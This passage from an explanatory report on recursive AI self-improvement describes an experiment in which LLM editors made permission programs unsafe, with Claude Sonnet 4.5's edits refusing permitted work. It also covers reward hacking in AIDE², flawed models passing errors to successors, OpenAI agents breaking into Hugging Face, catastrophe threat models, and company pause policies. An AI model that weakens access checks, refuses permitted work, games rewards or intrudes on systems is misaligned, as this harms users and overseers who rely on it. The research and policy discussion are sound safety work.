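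Each of 72 editing histories underwent changes of this kind after four rounds of edits. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to refuse permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did all the original programs.

Whether the flaw lasted depended on how the system chose the program to run. In another 48 histories, Zhang and colleagues used search components from OpenEvolve, an open-source program-evolution system, and the Darwin Gödel Machine. These are the results after 60 edits in each history, the first 20 of which were the same under both rules:

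| How the system chose the program | Unsafe on the original tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| By scores from before the rule change | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| By refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every case the archive also contained a correct program. The system ignored it because the unsafe program still had a better score from the old tests.

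Detecting a failure didn't always fix it either. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Keeping the current program when nothing passed left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe. Repairs also worked better when the editors revised the original instead of the failed version. After six rounds on the same 42 failed programs, one was still unsafe when they revised the original, compared with 14 when they revised the failed version.

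The programs could be safe and still improve. In a larger set of runs, those that had to pass all the tests ended up fully correct and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of testing.

AIDE² provides evidence in the other direction, since its later agents did less reward hacking even though nobody had selected for that. The two results are compatible, because flaws can persist but good selection can remove them. AIDE² selected agents by a hidden grade, which may have favoured honest solutions, while the unsafe permission programs survived because their scores were out of date.

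Both experiments changed code around fixed models instead of training new ones. An editor can find and replace a faulty line of code, but a bad tendency in a model may be spread across billions of weights. Zhang and colleagues also had a correct original to return to and exact rules for what counted as unauthorised. No developer has a model that is known to be free of flaws, and going back to an older model means losing the abilities gained since. Because the editors in the study never changed, a flaw in a program couldn't affect the editor's judgement. But a flawed model that writes training data for its successor, or grades it, could pass on its own mistakes.

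Training each new model from scratch may reduce the risk, because the developer doesn't copy the old model's weights. A flaw can then pass only through what the old model contributed, such as data, grades or code. People can inspect or replace these, though this gets harder as AI does more of the work.

### From lost control to catastrophe

Losing control of an AI system would not by itself be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to influence the future. A disaster ends in one of these only if the harm spreads, people fail to stop it and recovery fails. Showing that a disaster would cause extinction is especially hard because people live in so many places and circumstances.

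People might become disempowered without a disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they had no practical way to take them back. Handing AI research to AI systems could be part of this process, but delegation is reversible as long as people can still replace the systems and change the arrangement.

Self-improvement could also lead to catastrophe by concentrating power, even if the models do exactly what their owners ask. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and that governments could use such productivity for mass surveillance or manipulation. To gain decisive power, however, a group would also have to stay well ahead of its competitors and overcome legal and political resistance.

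The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. Turing Post objects that a claim of this size needs more than a statement of personal belief, and asks how people reach such estimates and what evidence would change them.

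Suppose each of the first four steps has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, and that catastrophe has a 25% chance of following if all four are true. The total risk is then about 10%. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance instead, and the last figure stays at 25%, the risk is about 1.6%. Reasonable people could choose either set of numbers. This calculation covers only one route to catastrophe, and others, such as people misusing AI, don't depend on self-improvement.

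### What companies and governments are doing

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls because current methods reach their limits or chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks current evidence points to this future. In the third, AI systems build their successors by themselves, and the supply of compute largely determines the pace. Anthropic is least certain how alignment would turn out in this case. The models might solve problems that people couldn't, choose to halt development, or misbehave more with each generation.

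AI companies try to identify dangerous stages in advance through their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such policies, and includes automated AI research among the capabilities for which companies set thresholds. OpenAI's framework has a category for AI self-improvement, and one indicator of its highest tier, Critical, is progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace from a somewhat different baseline, so the same acceleration could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

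OpenAI has been revising its framework since August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the company's responses as more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research. OpenAI now applies safeguards before release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it isolates models during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff start to use them.

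OpenAI also wants people to stay in the self-improvement loop. Some critics want a firmer limit. One of them, a physics professor, calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

Britain's AISI has set out actions that developers could take on automated research, and has described evidence that would help governments and the public follow it. It is also working with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't intend to impose requirements. The parliamentary committee finds that voluntary practice leaves gaps, including a lack of controls on the internal use of models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development. CSET recommends better access to company data, since the public now depends on what companies choose to release.

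Leaders of both companies have called for ways to slow down together. Anthropic expects it would slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. A joint pause would need several companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. This is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and any company that secretly continued could take the lead.

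Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI says it has already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some disadvantage to competitors. Its proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit or what developers must do to pass it. Anthropic likewise doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.
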